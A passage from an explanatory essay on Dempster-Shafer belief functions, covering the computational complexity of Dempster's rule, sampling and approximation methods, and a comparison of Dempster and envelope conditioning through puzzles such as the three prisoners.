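After three reports, all seven non-empty sets of suspects have some mass, so a fourth witness cannot add a focal set. The mass in conflict is 0.24. In general, k witnesses who each name a different set can produce up to 2ᵏ focal sets, but no more than the 2ⁿ subsets of a frame of n answers. Ten witnesses who all name John produce only two focal sets.

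A frame of 20 answers has 1,048,576 subsets. Storing a number for each takes only about 8 megabytes. But if two belief functions have mass on every subset, combining them the obvious way, by multiplying every mass in one by every mass in the other, takes about 1.1 trillion multiplications. Adding one answer to the frame doubles the storage and quadruples the number of multiplications.

A Bayesian with the same 20 answers stores 20 probabilities. Updating on each independent report takes 20 multiplications and a rescaling, however many reports came before it.

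### The fast Möbius transform

*Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (Kennes and Smets, 2013) gives a much faster way to combine full belief functions. It uses the form of Dempster's rule that multiplies commonalities (a set's commonality is the total mass of the sets that contain it). The slow part is converting masses to commonalities and back. Converting directly from the definition takes about 3.5 billion additions for 20 answers.

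Their method makes one pass through the sets for each answer. Peter's pass adds the current value of each set that contains Peter to the value of the same set without him. The passes for John and Mary work the same way. The table starts from the masses before the barman spoke.

| Set | Mass | After Peter's pass | After John's pass | After Mary's pass (commonality) | Barman's commonality | Product |
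|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| {Peter} | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| {John} | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| {Mary} | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| {Peter, John} | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| {Peter, Mary} | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| {John, Mary} | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| {Peter, John, Mary} | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

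The row for {Peter} receives the 0.32 on {Peter, John} during John's pass. The 0.08 on the whole frame moves to {Peter, Mary} during John's pass and from there to {Peter} during Mary's. The mass on a set has exactly one route to each of its subsets, so the method never counts a mass twice.

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, so it can be computed without the other rows. Repeating the three passes with subtraction instead of addition turns the products back into masses. The mass of {John} is 0.24 and that of {Peter} is 0.16, as in the earlier table, and dividing by 0.76 removes the conflict.

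The transform took 12 additions here. For n answers it takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 10.5 million for 20 answers. Kennes and Smets prove that no other way of arranging such additions uses fewer. By their count, computing the combined plausibilities of all sets from two mass functions over 20 answers takes about 35,000 times fewer additions and a million times fewer multiplications this way than with the obvious method.

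Bayesians use the same transform for a different purpose. *Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012) applies it to finding out from data which variables depend directly on which. The amount of computation again grows exponentially, here with the number of variables, because the calculation runs over sets of them.

The transform processes every subset, even if nearly all of them have no mass. Combining two witness reports with two focal sets each takes only four products, whereas the transform would need over 30 million additions if the frame had 20 answers. Kennes and Smets acknowledge that mass functions usually have few focal sets in practice and that they have not dealt with this case.

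### Why exact combination is hard

The fast transform still takes exponential time, and there is good reason to doubt that any exact method can avoid this for all inputs. In 1990, Pekka Orponen proved that computing with Dempster's rule is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, where checking a proposed solution is easy, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

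*Combining Uncertain Evidence* (Pinto Prieto, 2024) gives a version of the proof that is easy to restate in terms of testimony. Suppose each witness clears one or more suspects and nobody clears Mary. The belief in Mary's guilt is the probability that the reliable witnesses together clear everyone else. If each witness is reliable with probability 0.5, all combinations of reliable and unreliable witnesses are equally likely, so calculating the belief amounts to counting the groups of witnesses that together clear all the other suspects.

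For instance, suppose one witness clears Peter, a second clears John and a third clears both. Five of the eight possible groups of reliable witnesses clear both men: the four that include the third witness, and the one made up of only the first two. The belief in Mary is therefore 5/8. With 50 witnesses there are about 10¹⁵ groups. Any fast way to compute the belief would also quickly count the solutions of a large family of logical formulas, a problem known to be #P-complete.

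Orponen's proof used sources that spread their mass over several sets. Pinto Prieto shows that the problem stays hard if each source names a single set, as an ordinary witness does, and the question is about one suspect. The difficulty comes from vague reports. The problem is hard even if no report excludes more than three answers, but it is easy if every report narrows the possibilities to at most three, because intersecting these sets cannot produce larger ones. With 20 answers, there are only 1,350 non-empty sets of three or fewer.

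The hardness result concerns cases in which both the number of reports and the number of possible answers grow. Two mass functions are easy to combine if they are written out set by set. A million reports about three suspects are also easy to combine, because there are at most seven non-empty sets to update. Changing how the theory treats evidence does not make the computation much easier. *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) proposes a model that includes Dempster's rule as a special case, and computing belief in that model is also #P-complete.

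The plausibility of a single answer can be computed without this difficulty, because it is the same as the answer's commonality, apart from the rescaling. Multiplying one number per source for each answer therefore ranks the answers by plausibility. After the barman's report, the products for Peter, John and Mary are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20, so John is still the most plausible culprit. A Bayesian update uses the same kind of arithmetic. Computing how much belief the evidence commits to an answer is harder, because it requires knowing how the reports overlap.

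### Reports about single answers

The cost falls sharply if sources may put mass only on single answers and on the whole frame. Two different answers have nothing in common, and intersecting an answer with the frame changes nothing, so the combined masses are again on single answers and the frame. Before rescaling, the mass on an answer x is

m₁(x) × m₂(x) + m₁(x) × m₂(frame) + m₁(frame) × m₂(x),

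and the mass on the frame is m₁(frame) × m₂(frame). That makes 3n + 1 products. For 20 answers it is 61 instead of 1.1 trillion, and the number grows in proportion to the number of answers.

For a yes-or-no question, the restriction loses nothing, because the two answers and the frame are the only non-empty sets. The Fred and thermometer examples therefore need no change. With three or more answers, though, a witness can't support "a man" without either favouring one man or supporting both equally. Putting the first witness's 0.8 on the whole frame discards the report, while splitting it equally gives Peter and John 0.4 each.

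The second choice has odd consequences when reports are combined. Suppose we also split the 0.6 for glasses equally between John and Mary. Dempster's rule then gives John a belief of 0.53, Peter 0.25 and Mary 0.09, whereas the full calculation gave John 0.48 and the others nothing. The split also creates a conflict of 0.36 between two compatible reports. Allowing pairs of answers as well would solve the problem here, and *INFOGATHERER* (2026), a question-answering system built on a language model, does this. With 20 answers, 211 sets are then permitted.

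Reports that deny a single answer are also manageable, although they can produce a great many focal sets. Jeff Barnett showed in *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1981) that the computing time need only grow linearly with the number of answers if every report supports or denies a single answer. Suppose 20 witnesses each clear a different one of 21 suspects. Their reports produce over a million focal sets. The belief that the remaining suspect is guilty can be found without listing these sets, because it equals the probability that all the witnesses are reliable. If each has a reliability of 0.8, this is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01.

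Other kinds of structure allow similar shortcuts. In *Dempster's Rule for Evidence Ordered in a Complete Directed Acyclic Graph*, the possible answers are whole routes through a network, and each report concerns one stop or one direct step between stops. For each route, the algorithm works out the logical conditions under which the evidence supports it.

### Hypotheses arranged in a tree

Medical evidence often points to a group of diseases rather than a single one, so Barnett's condition is too narrow for it. Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe used the example of jaundice caused by blocked bile flow. Hepatitis and cirrhosis are causes inside the liver, and gallstones and pancreatic cancer are causes outside it. The four diseases have 15 non-empty subsets, but a doctor's evidence usually bears on one disease or on one of the two groups. These six sets and the whole frame form a tree, in which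 any two sets either have no members in common or one contains the other.

Gordon and Shortliffe used the tree for a fast approximation to Dempster's rule. Shafer and Logan later found an exact polynomial-time algorithm. It accepts evidence for or against any set in the tree and gives the belief and plausibility of those sets and their complements. It does not give them for other sets that combine diseases from different branches, such as "hepatitis or gallstones".

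A single report for "hepatitis or gallstones" would also mean that the sets no longer form a tree. Pinto Prieto and de Haan (2022), in *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination*, show that a program can check in polynomial time whether a body of evidence fits into a tree. If it does not, finding the smallest number of sets to leave out is NP-hard, though feasible when that number is small. Since it is hard to justify leaving out evidence because it is awkward to compute with, they also give an algorithm that keeps all the evidence. The computation it needs grows steeply only as the evidence departs further from a tree.

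Pinto Prieto's thesis describes another exact approach, which translates the reports into a logical formula. A program then converts the formula into a form whose solutions are easy to count. This conversion can take exponential time, but the program can then compute the combined result quickly. The converted formula is reusable, so the approach suits someone who can do the conversion in advance.

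### Networks of questions

So far there has been only one question. If the detective asks 20 yes-or-no questions at once, the frame has 1,048,576 combinations of answers and 2^1,048,576 subsets. No computer could list that many subsets, so the fast transform is useless at this scale.

Prakash Shenoy and Shafer avoided building the large frame by keeping each piece of evidence with the questions it concerns. Suppose the 20 questions form a chain, where each item of evidence links one question to the next. The first two questions have four combinations of answers, which have 16 subsets. A program combines the evidence on those two questions, works out a belief function for the second question alone, and passes it to the pair containing the second and third. It continues to the end of the chain, handling no more than two questions at a time, and gets the same answer as it would on the full frame.

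This works well only if the questions fall into small clusters. Wilson (2013) points out in *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* that the method still needs the largest cluster to have a small frame. Five yes-or-no questions linked by the evidence have 32 combinations of answers, and those combinations have about 4.3 billion subsets.

Bayesian networks use the same kind of message passing and are also hard to compute with when clusters are large, but a probability function for five linked questions needs only 32 numbers. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is also #P-hard, however, and the example of the three witnesses who cleared Peter and John shows why. Its network has a node for each witness's reliability, a node for each man that is true if a reliable witness clears him, and a last node that is true if both men are cleared. The last node has probability 5/8, so computing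 its probability for many witnesses and suspects requires the same count as before.

How the two methods compare therefore depends on the problem. For one question with independent reports, Bayesian updating takes far less computation. When many questions are linked, or many sources influence one another, Bayesian updating also faces exponential growth, but usually in the number of combinations of answers rather than in the much larger number of sets of those combinations.

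### Sampling

A program can also estimate a belief without listing any focal sets. Wilson's algorithm does this by running repeated trials. In each trial, it randomly labels each witness reliable or unreliable, using the stated reliabilities, and intersects the sets that the reliable witnesses named. If the intersection is empty, it discards the trial and runs another. The estimate of the belief is the share of the remaining trials in which the intersection lies inside the claim.

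The number of trials depends on the accuracy required and not on the size of the frame. Wilson requires three standard deviations of the estimate to fit within the permitted error. An error of 0.05 then takes 900 trials, 0.01 takes 22,500 and 0.001 takes 2.25 million. The time per trial grows only in proportion to the number of witnesses times the number of answers. This is consistent with the #P result, which is about exact values. Sampling does poorly where the exact value is very small, as with the belief of 0.01 in the last of the 21 suspects, because an error of 0.05 would be five times as large as the belief itself.

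Wilson tested the algorithm on a Sun workstation with 1,000 trials and a conflict of 0.5. He compared its running time with that of an exact algorithm of his own that avoids listing the masses, and with the least time any method would need to compute every mass.

| Witnesses and answers (of each) | Sampling | Wilson's exact algorithm | Computing every mass (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
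| 20 | 11 seconds | 13 seconds | 1 minute |
| 30 | 15 seconds | 3 minutes | 1 day |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 2 hours (rough upper bound) | 3,000 years |

The machine performed about 10,000 multiplications a second. At a billion a second, the 3,000-year computation would take 13 days, but one with 80 witnesses and 80 answers would still take 38 million years.

The algorithm slows down when the sources conflict, because it has to discard more attempts. With a conflict of K, it needs 1/(1 − K) attempts on average for each usable trial. That is two for a conflict of 0.5, nearly five for Fred and the thermometer, and 10,000 for Zadeh's two doctors. Wilson did not see this as a great problem, because he thought extremely high conflict usually suggests that one should not be using Dempster's rule.

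Shafer was less optimistic in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992). He expected conflict to grow steadily as evidence accumulates and eventually limit the method. For example, ten unrelated disagreements like the one between Fred and the thermometer, none of them alarming alone, together leave one usable attempt in about 6.6 million. Wilson's defence works for a single violent contradiction but not for many ordinary ones. Both men thought that sampling within a network of small clusters would help, since each cluster contains less conflict, but Shafer warned that large clusters could still make sampling infeasible.

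Sampling also works for more than lists of answers. Wilson (2013), in *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic*, treats belief in a claim as the probability that the reliable sources' statements are enough to prove it, so the statements can be rules, such as "if he is a Quaker, he is a pacifist". Each trial selects some of the rules and checks whether the claim follows from them, which takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary logical proof.

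### Dropping and merging focal sets

The remaining option is to simplify the mass function after each combination. *Approximations for Decision Making in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Bauer, 2013) compares several ways of doing this. Its example has five answers, a to e, and masses of 0.5 on {a, b}, 0.3 on {a, c, d}, 0.1 on {c}, 0.05 on {c, d} and 0.05 on {d, e}.

The k-l-x method drops the smallest masses and rescales the rest. Summarization merges the smallest focal sets into their union. Bauer's own method, D1, moves the small masses to larger sets that it keeps, or to the whole frame if necessary. The Bayesian approximation replaces the belief function with probabilities proportional to the plausibilities of the single answers.

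The last column of the table gives the largest error in the probability used for betting, over all sets of answers. This probability comes from dividing each mass equally among the answers in its set.

| Method | Result | Belief in c (exactly 0.1) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-l-x | {a, b} 0.556, {a, c, d} 0.333, {c} 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| Summarization | {a, b} 0.5, {a, c, d} 0.3, {c, d, e} 0.2 | 0 | 0.058 |
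| D1 | {a, b} 0.5, {a, c, d} 0.475, whole frame 0.025 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Bayesian | a 0.364, b 0.227, c 0.205, d 0.182, e 0.023 | 0.205 | 0.045 |

All four methods keep a as the best bet. D1 has the largest error here, but it did much better in Bauer's main test, which used a frame of 32 answers and random mass functions with eight focal sets each. After five combinations, the exact result had about 1,600 focal sets on average and sometimes more than 7,000, which D1 cut to 8 or 30.

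The most accurate method in that test was a version of k-l-x that dropped about 1% of the mass at each step, but it left 440 focal sets on average. Among the methods that kept no more than about 30, D1 was the most accurate for the first few combinations. The Bayesian approximation matched it after four or five combinations, as the evidence became more specific. Summarization was the least accurate for the number of focal sets it kept.

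The Bayesian approximation gives the same result whether one simplifies belief functions before or after combining them, so its errors do not build up. But it removes the gap between belief and plausibility, which is the main reason for using belief functions.

Random examples may also understate the danger of dropping small masses. If each of Zadeh's doctors dropped the 0.01 on a tumour before combining their opinions, they would have no diagnosis in common and Dempster's rule would give no answer. This failure cannot happen with discounted reports if the program keeps the mass on the whole frame.

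### Quantum circuits

Some recent work tries to avoid the exponential growth in computation by using quantum computers. *Quantum Information Fusion and Correction under the Transferable Belief Model* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses one qubit, or quantum bit, for each answer. Measuring all the qubits gives a string of zeros and ones that picks out a set of answers, and the probability of getting a given set is its mass. Once two mass functions are encoded this way, combining them takes a number of operations that grows only linearly with the number of answers.

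That count leaves out the computation needed to prepare the states, which is exponential for an arbitrary mass function. Each measurement also yields only one random focal set, as does each trial of Wilson's algorithm on an ordinary computer. For witness reports, a trial of Wilson's algorithm already takes little computation. The circuits use Smets's version of the rule, which leaves conflict on the empty set, so getting Dempster's result requires discarding the measurements that yield the empty set, which causes the same slowdown.

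Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, address the computation needed to prepare a mass function by training a circuit to produce one directly from data such as an image. They can read off the plausibilities of single answers efficiently. A technique called amplitude estimation could reduce the number of runs needed for an error of 0.001 from the order of a million to the order of a thousand, but it requires longer circuits. Reading out all the masses remains inefficient when many sets have nonzero mass. The training fits only the plausibilities of single answers, which many different mass functions can share, so the masses on larger sets depend partly on the design of the circuit and not just on the evidence.

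## Learning a fact: three rules for conditioning

So far the detective has had only reports, any of which might be wrong. Suppose she now learns for certain that the murderer was blond, and that John and Mary are blond but Peter is not. She still has the drunk witness's report that the murderer was a man, which puts a mass of 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on the whole frame. How strongly should she believe that John did it?

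A Bayesian who learns B uses

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Under the even prior, her probabilities after the witness's report were 9/19 for Peter, 9/19 for John and 1/19 for Mary. Ruling out Peter raises John's probability to (9/19)/(10/19) = 0.9.

Dempster conditioning moves the 0.8 to {John}, the part of {Peter, John} that the fact leaves possible, and the 0.2 to {John, Mary}. John then has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. If the fact leaves nothing of a set, the rule drops its mass and rescales the rest. This is the same as using Dempster's rule to combine the belief function with another that has all its mass on B. The formulas are

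Pl(A|B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B) and Bel(A|B) = 1 − Pl(not-A|B).

Envelope conditioning gives the lowest and highest results that Bayes' rule can produce from any probability function within the bounds set by the beliefs and plausibilities. To make A as improbable as possible given B, we want as little probability as possible on "A and B" and as much as possible on "not-A and B". A single probability function can do both. Each mass goes to "not-A and B" if its set overlaps that proposition, and otherwise outside B if it can. Only the masses that lie wholly inside "A and B" have to stay there. So

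Bel(A|B) = Bel(A and B) / (Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B)),

and by the same reasoning

Pl(A|B) = Pl(A and B) / (Pl(A and B) + Bel(not-A and B)).

For John, these give 0/(0 + 0.2) = 0 and 1/(1 + 0) = 1, so the detective ends up knowing nothing about whether he did it.

Fagin and Halpern (2013) prove in *A new approach to updating beliefs* that this rule always turns a belief function into another belief function. They also found its formula in several earlier works, including Dempster's 1967 paper. They define the rule only when the belief in B is above zero, but the belief in "John or Mary" was zero. Some probability functions within the bounds therefore give B a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule does not work for those functions. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, leave them out, as the calculation for John does.

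The two rules disagree about John because Dempster conditioning keeps the probability that the witness was sober at 0.8, while envelope conditioning allows it to change. If the witness was sober and the man he saw was Peter, the murderer could not have been blond. Someone who had strongly suspected Peter should therefore conclude from the blond hair that the witness was probably drunk. Envelope conditioning's lower bound of 0 comes from the extreme case in which a sober witness could only have seen Peter.

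### The three prisoners

A well-known puzzle shows what each rule assumes. In Shafer's version, one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed and the other two will go free. Art gives each man a 1/3 probability of being executed. The guard knows who will be executed but may not tell Art his own fate. Art persuades him to name one prisoner who will go free, and the guard truthfully says "Carl".

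If Art conditions on the fact that Carl will go free, his probability of dying becomes (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. It would also have become 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. Art's probability of dying would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gave, which cannot be right.

To do better, Art has to consider what the guard might say as well as who will die. The guard has a choice only if Art is the one to die. Let c be the probability that the guard names Carl in that case.

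| Who dies | Whom the guard names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Carl | c/3 |
| Art | Bob | (1 − c)/3 |
| Bob | Carl | 1/3 |
| Carl | Bob | 1/3 |

**Bayes' rule.** The guard names Carl with probability c/3 + 1/3, so Art's probability of dying is (c/3)/(c/3 + 1/3) = c/(1 + c). If the guard chooses by tossing a coin, c is 1/2 and Art's probability of dying is still 1/3, while Bob's has risen to 2/3.

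**Dempster conditioning.** Without a value for c, Art puts a mass of 1/3 on the set of two cases in which he dies, and 1/3 on each of the other two cases. When the guard names Carl, the mass on Art dying moves to the one case left in its set, the mass on Bob dying stays where it is, and the mass on Carl dying is removed. Rescaling gives Art and Bob 1/2 each. The formula gives the same result, since it divides the plausibility that Art dies and the guard names Carl, 1/3, by the plausibility that the guard names Carl, 2/3. Art's belief that he will die is also 1/2, so belief and plausibility are equal and no uncertainty about the number remains.

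**Envelope conditioning.** The belief that Art dies and the guard names Carl is 0, because the guard might have named Bob. The plausibility that someone else dies and the guard names Carl is 1/3. The lower bound is 0/(0 + 1/3) = 0, and the upper bound is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. These are the bounds of c/(1 + c) as c goes from 0 to 1.

Fagin and Halpern explain that Dempster's 1/2 is the Bayesian answer for a guard who names Carl whenever he can, so c is 1. If the guard had said "Bob", Dempster conditioning would again have given 1/2, but that is the Bayesian answer for a guard who names Bob whenever he can, and no guard can have both habits.

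| Probability of naming Carl if Art is to die | Art's probability of dying after "Carl" | After "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

In every row, the average of the two answers, weighted by how often the guard gives each, is 1/3, so if one answer raises Art's probability of dying, the other must lower it. Gong and Meng show that ignoring this can cost money. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Art dies. Art should be willing to sell one for 40 cents when the probability is 1/3, and to buy it back for 45 cents when it is 1/2. If he uses Dempster conditioning, he will make both trades whatever the guard says, and lose 5 cents for certain.

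### Protocols

According to Shafer, conditioning is strictly justified only when one has a protocol, a rule for what one would learn in each possible case. Art lacks a complete protocol because he knows what the guard will say if Bob or Carl is to die, but not what the guard will say if Art himself is to die.

The same words can mean different things under different protocols. Suppose Art had asked, "Will Carl go free?" and the guard had to answer yes or no. The guard would say yes if either Art or Bob was to die, so a yes should raise Art's probability of dying to 1/2. A no would lower it to 0. Or suppose the guard names one of the two men who will go free at random, even if that man is Art. He then names Carl half the time if Art is to die and half the time if Bob is, so 1/2 is again correct. In the original puzzle, 1/2 is wrong because the guard must never name Art.

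In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss the general condition, called coarsening at random, under which conditioning on what a report says gives the right answer. The report must have been equally likely in every case that it leaves open. If Bob is to die, the guard is certain to name Carl, so for the name "Carl" to meet this condition, he must also be certain to name Carl if Art is to die. But then the name "Bob" would prove that Art is safe, while conditioning on Bob's release would wrongly give Art a 1/2 chance of dying. So however the guard chooses between the names, simple conditioning can't be correct for both. Grünwald and Halpern also show that simple conditioning is correct whatever the probabilities only if the possible reports never overlap, as with the answers to a yes-or-no question.

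A common Bayesian reply is that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it, as the calculation with c does. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, objects that this reply assumes a protocol, which people often cannot supply. He pictures a protocol as a tree that branches with each new piece of information. Three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order have eight possible sequences of answers, which form 256 sets. But someone working through the questions can only be at one of 15 points in the tree, counting the start and the ends. The protocol therefore cannot justify a rule that allows conditioning on each of the 256 sets.

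Everyday information is often harder to fit into a tree than this. In a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier called Judy Benjamin radios her headquarters and is told that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. Grünwald and Halpern remark that she could hardly have listed beforehand everything headquarters might say.

Shafer thinks a Bayesian argument can still be persuasive without a protocol if nothing has systematically biased the choice of information. The guard's choice is biased, because whatever he says leaves Art among the men who might die.

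Shafer applies the same test to Dempster's rule and rejects its use here, so 1/2 is not his answer to the puzzle. The probabilities of 1/3 describe a random choice of who will die, and the guard's answer depends on the outcome of that choice. Shafer thinks the rule is easier to justify when the probabilities describe a source's reliability, estimated from its reports on many other subjects. With this restriction, the puzzle doesn't refute his theory, but users must notice the bias themselves because the calculation doesn't show that Art's 1/2 is wrong.

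### Kyburg's theorem and narrow intervals

*Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, a 1987 paper by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, describes the relation between the two rules in general terms. Kyburg proved that every belief function corresponds to a convex set of probability functions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of any two of its members. Each way of dividing the masses among the answers in their focal sets gives one probability function in the set. The belief in a proposition is the lowest probability that any of these functions gives it.

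Not every convex set of probability functions corresponds to a belief function. In an example that Kyburg credits to Teddy Seidenfeld, someone either tosses a fair coin twice or draws a coin from a bag and tosses it twice. In the bag, 40% of the coins have two heads and 60% have two tails. We do not know how often the person uses the bag. The lowest possible probability is 0.4 for heads on the first toss, 0.5 for tails on the second, and 0 for both. For a belief function, the belief that at least one of these happens would have to be at least 0.4 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.9, but its lowest probability is 0.75, when the person always uses the fair coin.

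Shafer accepts the mathematics but denies that the set means anything when a belief function comes from testimony, because he does not read such beliefs as bounds on probabilities.

Kyburg also proved that the interval from Dempster conditioning always lies inside the interval from applying Bayes' rule to the whole set. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) explain why in *Comment*. Dempster conditioning also applies Bayes' rule, but only to the probability functions in the set that make the learned fact as probable as possible. For Art, these are the functions with c equal to 1.

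Kyburg doubts that a narrower interval is an advantage. He imagines an urn of iron balls. In effect, 20% of the balls are white and magnetic, 10% are white and not magnetic, another 20% are either white and magnetic or black, and the rest are black. Someone draws a ball and tells us that it is white, and we want to know the probability that it is magnetic.

If all the doubtful balls are white, the probability that a white ball is magnetic is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If none are, it is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. Envelope conditioning gives the whole range from 0.67 to 0.8, whereas Dempster conditioning gives exactly 0.8, because a white ball is most probable when all the doubtful balls are white. Suppose a ticket costs 75 cents and pays $1 if the ball is magnetic. The buyer expects to gain 5 cents if the probability is 0.8, but to lose about 8 cents if it is 0.67. Under Dempster conditioning she should therefore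 buy the ticket, but this more definite advice rests on an assumption about the doubtful balls, because nothing we know about the urn rules out the lower probability. Kyburg suggests that if we need such an assumption to reach a decision, it should be part of the decision rule, not the rule for weighing evidence.

But he also gives an example that favors Dempster's rule of combination. Suppose that 70% of the soft berries in an area are good to eat, and so are 60% of the red ones. For a berry that is both soft and red, Dempster's rule gives 0.42/0.54 = 0.78. Someone who considers every probability function consistent with the two percentages can say only that the answer is between 0 and 1. The 0.78 is more useful, but it too depends on added assumptions. It would be justified if, for example, half of all berries were good, and softness and redness were independent both among the good berries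 and among the bad ones.

Augustin and Schollmeyer discuss a compromise that keeps every probability function that gives the learned fact at least, say, 75% of its highest possible probability. For Art, this means values of c from 0.5 to 1, and a probability of dying between 1/3 and 1/2. A threshold of 100% gives Dempster conditioning, and a threshold of 0% gives envelope conditioning. The compromise makes the assumption less extreme, but it does not solve Art's problem, because he gets the same range after "Bob" and so neither name can lower his probability of dying.

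### The case for envelope conditioning and its costs

Fagin and Halpern favour envelope conditioning partly because it respects the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If your belief in a claim would be at least 1/2 whether you learned that some fact is true or that it is false, it should be at least 1/2 already. Dempster conditioning violates this in Art's case, since his belief that he will die is 1/3 now and would be 1/2 after he heard either name. Envelope conditioning always satisfies the principle because, for each probability function in the set, the claim's present probability is an average of the two later ones. If all the later probabilities are at least 1/2, so are all the present ones, including the lowest.

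However, the principle only prevents a belief from being certain to rise. Whichever name Art hears, his belief that he will die falls from 1/3 to 0, while the plausibility of his dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2. He starts with an exact probability and is certain to finish with a vaguer one, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Gong and Meng discuss a starker case from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. We know nothing about who is likely to win. A witness to both events then tells us that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

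| | Before the witness speaks | Dempster conditioning | Envelope conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Boxer won | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

The results would be the same if the witness had said that the coin and the fight did not match in this way. So with either statement, envelope conditioning loses our knowledge of the coin, while Dempster conditioning adds knowledge of the fight without any basis. The loss is easier to defend, because if the boxer had a 90% chance of winning, the witness's statement would make heads 90% probable, and we have no idea what the boxer's chance was. Still, it is odd that we can predict the loss of precision before the witness speaks. Gong and Meng trace this to the rule finding its bounds separately for each possible statement. In the prisoners puzzle, the rule allows Art a probability of 1/2 after "Carl" and also after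 "Bob", although no single way for the guard to choose a name could justify both.

A listener who uses envelope conditioning also cannot learn from a state of total ignorance. Suppose she lets her prior for "slippery" take any value from 0 to 1, and each of Fred's announcements has a likelihood ratio of 9. A prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 1 stays at 1, so after a hundred independent announcements her range is still 0 to 1. Excluding only those two values doesn't help, because however much evidence she gets, some priors are close enough to 0 to stay near it. According to Kyburg, Dempster preferred his own rule partly because it is otherwise impossible to get useful results without prior information. Kyburg replies that the designers of expert systems don't need to start from nothing. Augustin and Schollmeyer mention a compromise in which the listener starts with a wide range of priors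 that excludes the extremes.

Another drawback is that the order in which one learns facts can affect the result if one stores only the new beliefs and plausibilities after each step, without the set of probability functions behind them. Fagin and Halpern give the example of a set in which two answers always have the same probability, somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2. The bounds of 1/4 and 1/2 don't show that the two probabilities are equal. Dempster conditioning gives the same result in either order. Shafer is not sure that order dependence matters, because a protocol fixes the order in which one can learn things.

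The two rules may also suit different tasks. Smets (2013), in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions*, borrows an example from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. In the first case, you toss a die and a reliable witness tells you that the result is even, so you revise your opinion about that die. In the second, you toss a hundred dice and decide to look only at the even ones, so you learn nothing new and just focus on a smaller group. Bayes' rule gives both the probability of a six in the first case and the proportion of sixes in the second, but with belief functions the two tasks can require different rules. Augustin and Schollmeyer connect envelope conditioning with focusing and Dempster conditioning with revision.

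That does not yet justify Dempster conditioning. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that anyone who uses it must explain why the learned fact leaves the probabilities of the source unchanged, as when the detective keeps the probability that the witness was sober at 0.8 after hearing about the blond hair. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, concedes that the objection succeeds against anyone who assumes the answers have a probability distribution, even an unknown one. Such a person should use envelope conditioning. Smets defends Dempster conditioning by rejecting that assumption.

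## The case for transferring belief without Bayes' rule

To escape Levi's objection, Smets built the transferable belief model without a probability function over the answers. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) describes this as one way of dealing with the usual Bayesian criticism of Dempster's rule, because it drops Dempster's mapping from sources to answers and gives belief directly to sets of answers. The argument has four premises:

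1. A person has a fixed amount of belief, divided into masses. Each mass supports a set of answers and, for lack of information, nothing narrower.
2. When she learns that some answers are impossible, each mass moves to whatever remains of its set.
3. No probability function over the single answers need exist. Anyone who says that there is one, even an unknown one, is already claiming extra information.
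4. Bayes' rule revises probability functions and nothing else.

So if her evidence supplies no probability function over the answers, she can't apply Bayes' rule, and she only needs to move the masses to revise her beliefs.

Smets also assumes that a person can always say which of two propositions she believes more strongly, or that she believes both equally. This lets him represent each belief with a single number. He admits that the assumption is substantive, since it excludes theories that describe belief by a set of probability functions. It therefore rules out envelope conditioning from the start.

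The second premise also fixes the relative sizes of the masses. If two sets have equal masses and the new fact rules out neither set entirely, the masses stay equal. Smets's main example in defense of the model shows why a Bayesian would dispute this.

### Three soldiers and three posts

An army camp has three posts, and a single guard occupies one of them. An officer picks the guard at random from three soldiers. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or post 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. Before the officer picks, each soldier writes down where he will go if chosen. An attacker knows all this, but not what the soldiers wrote or whom the officer picked.

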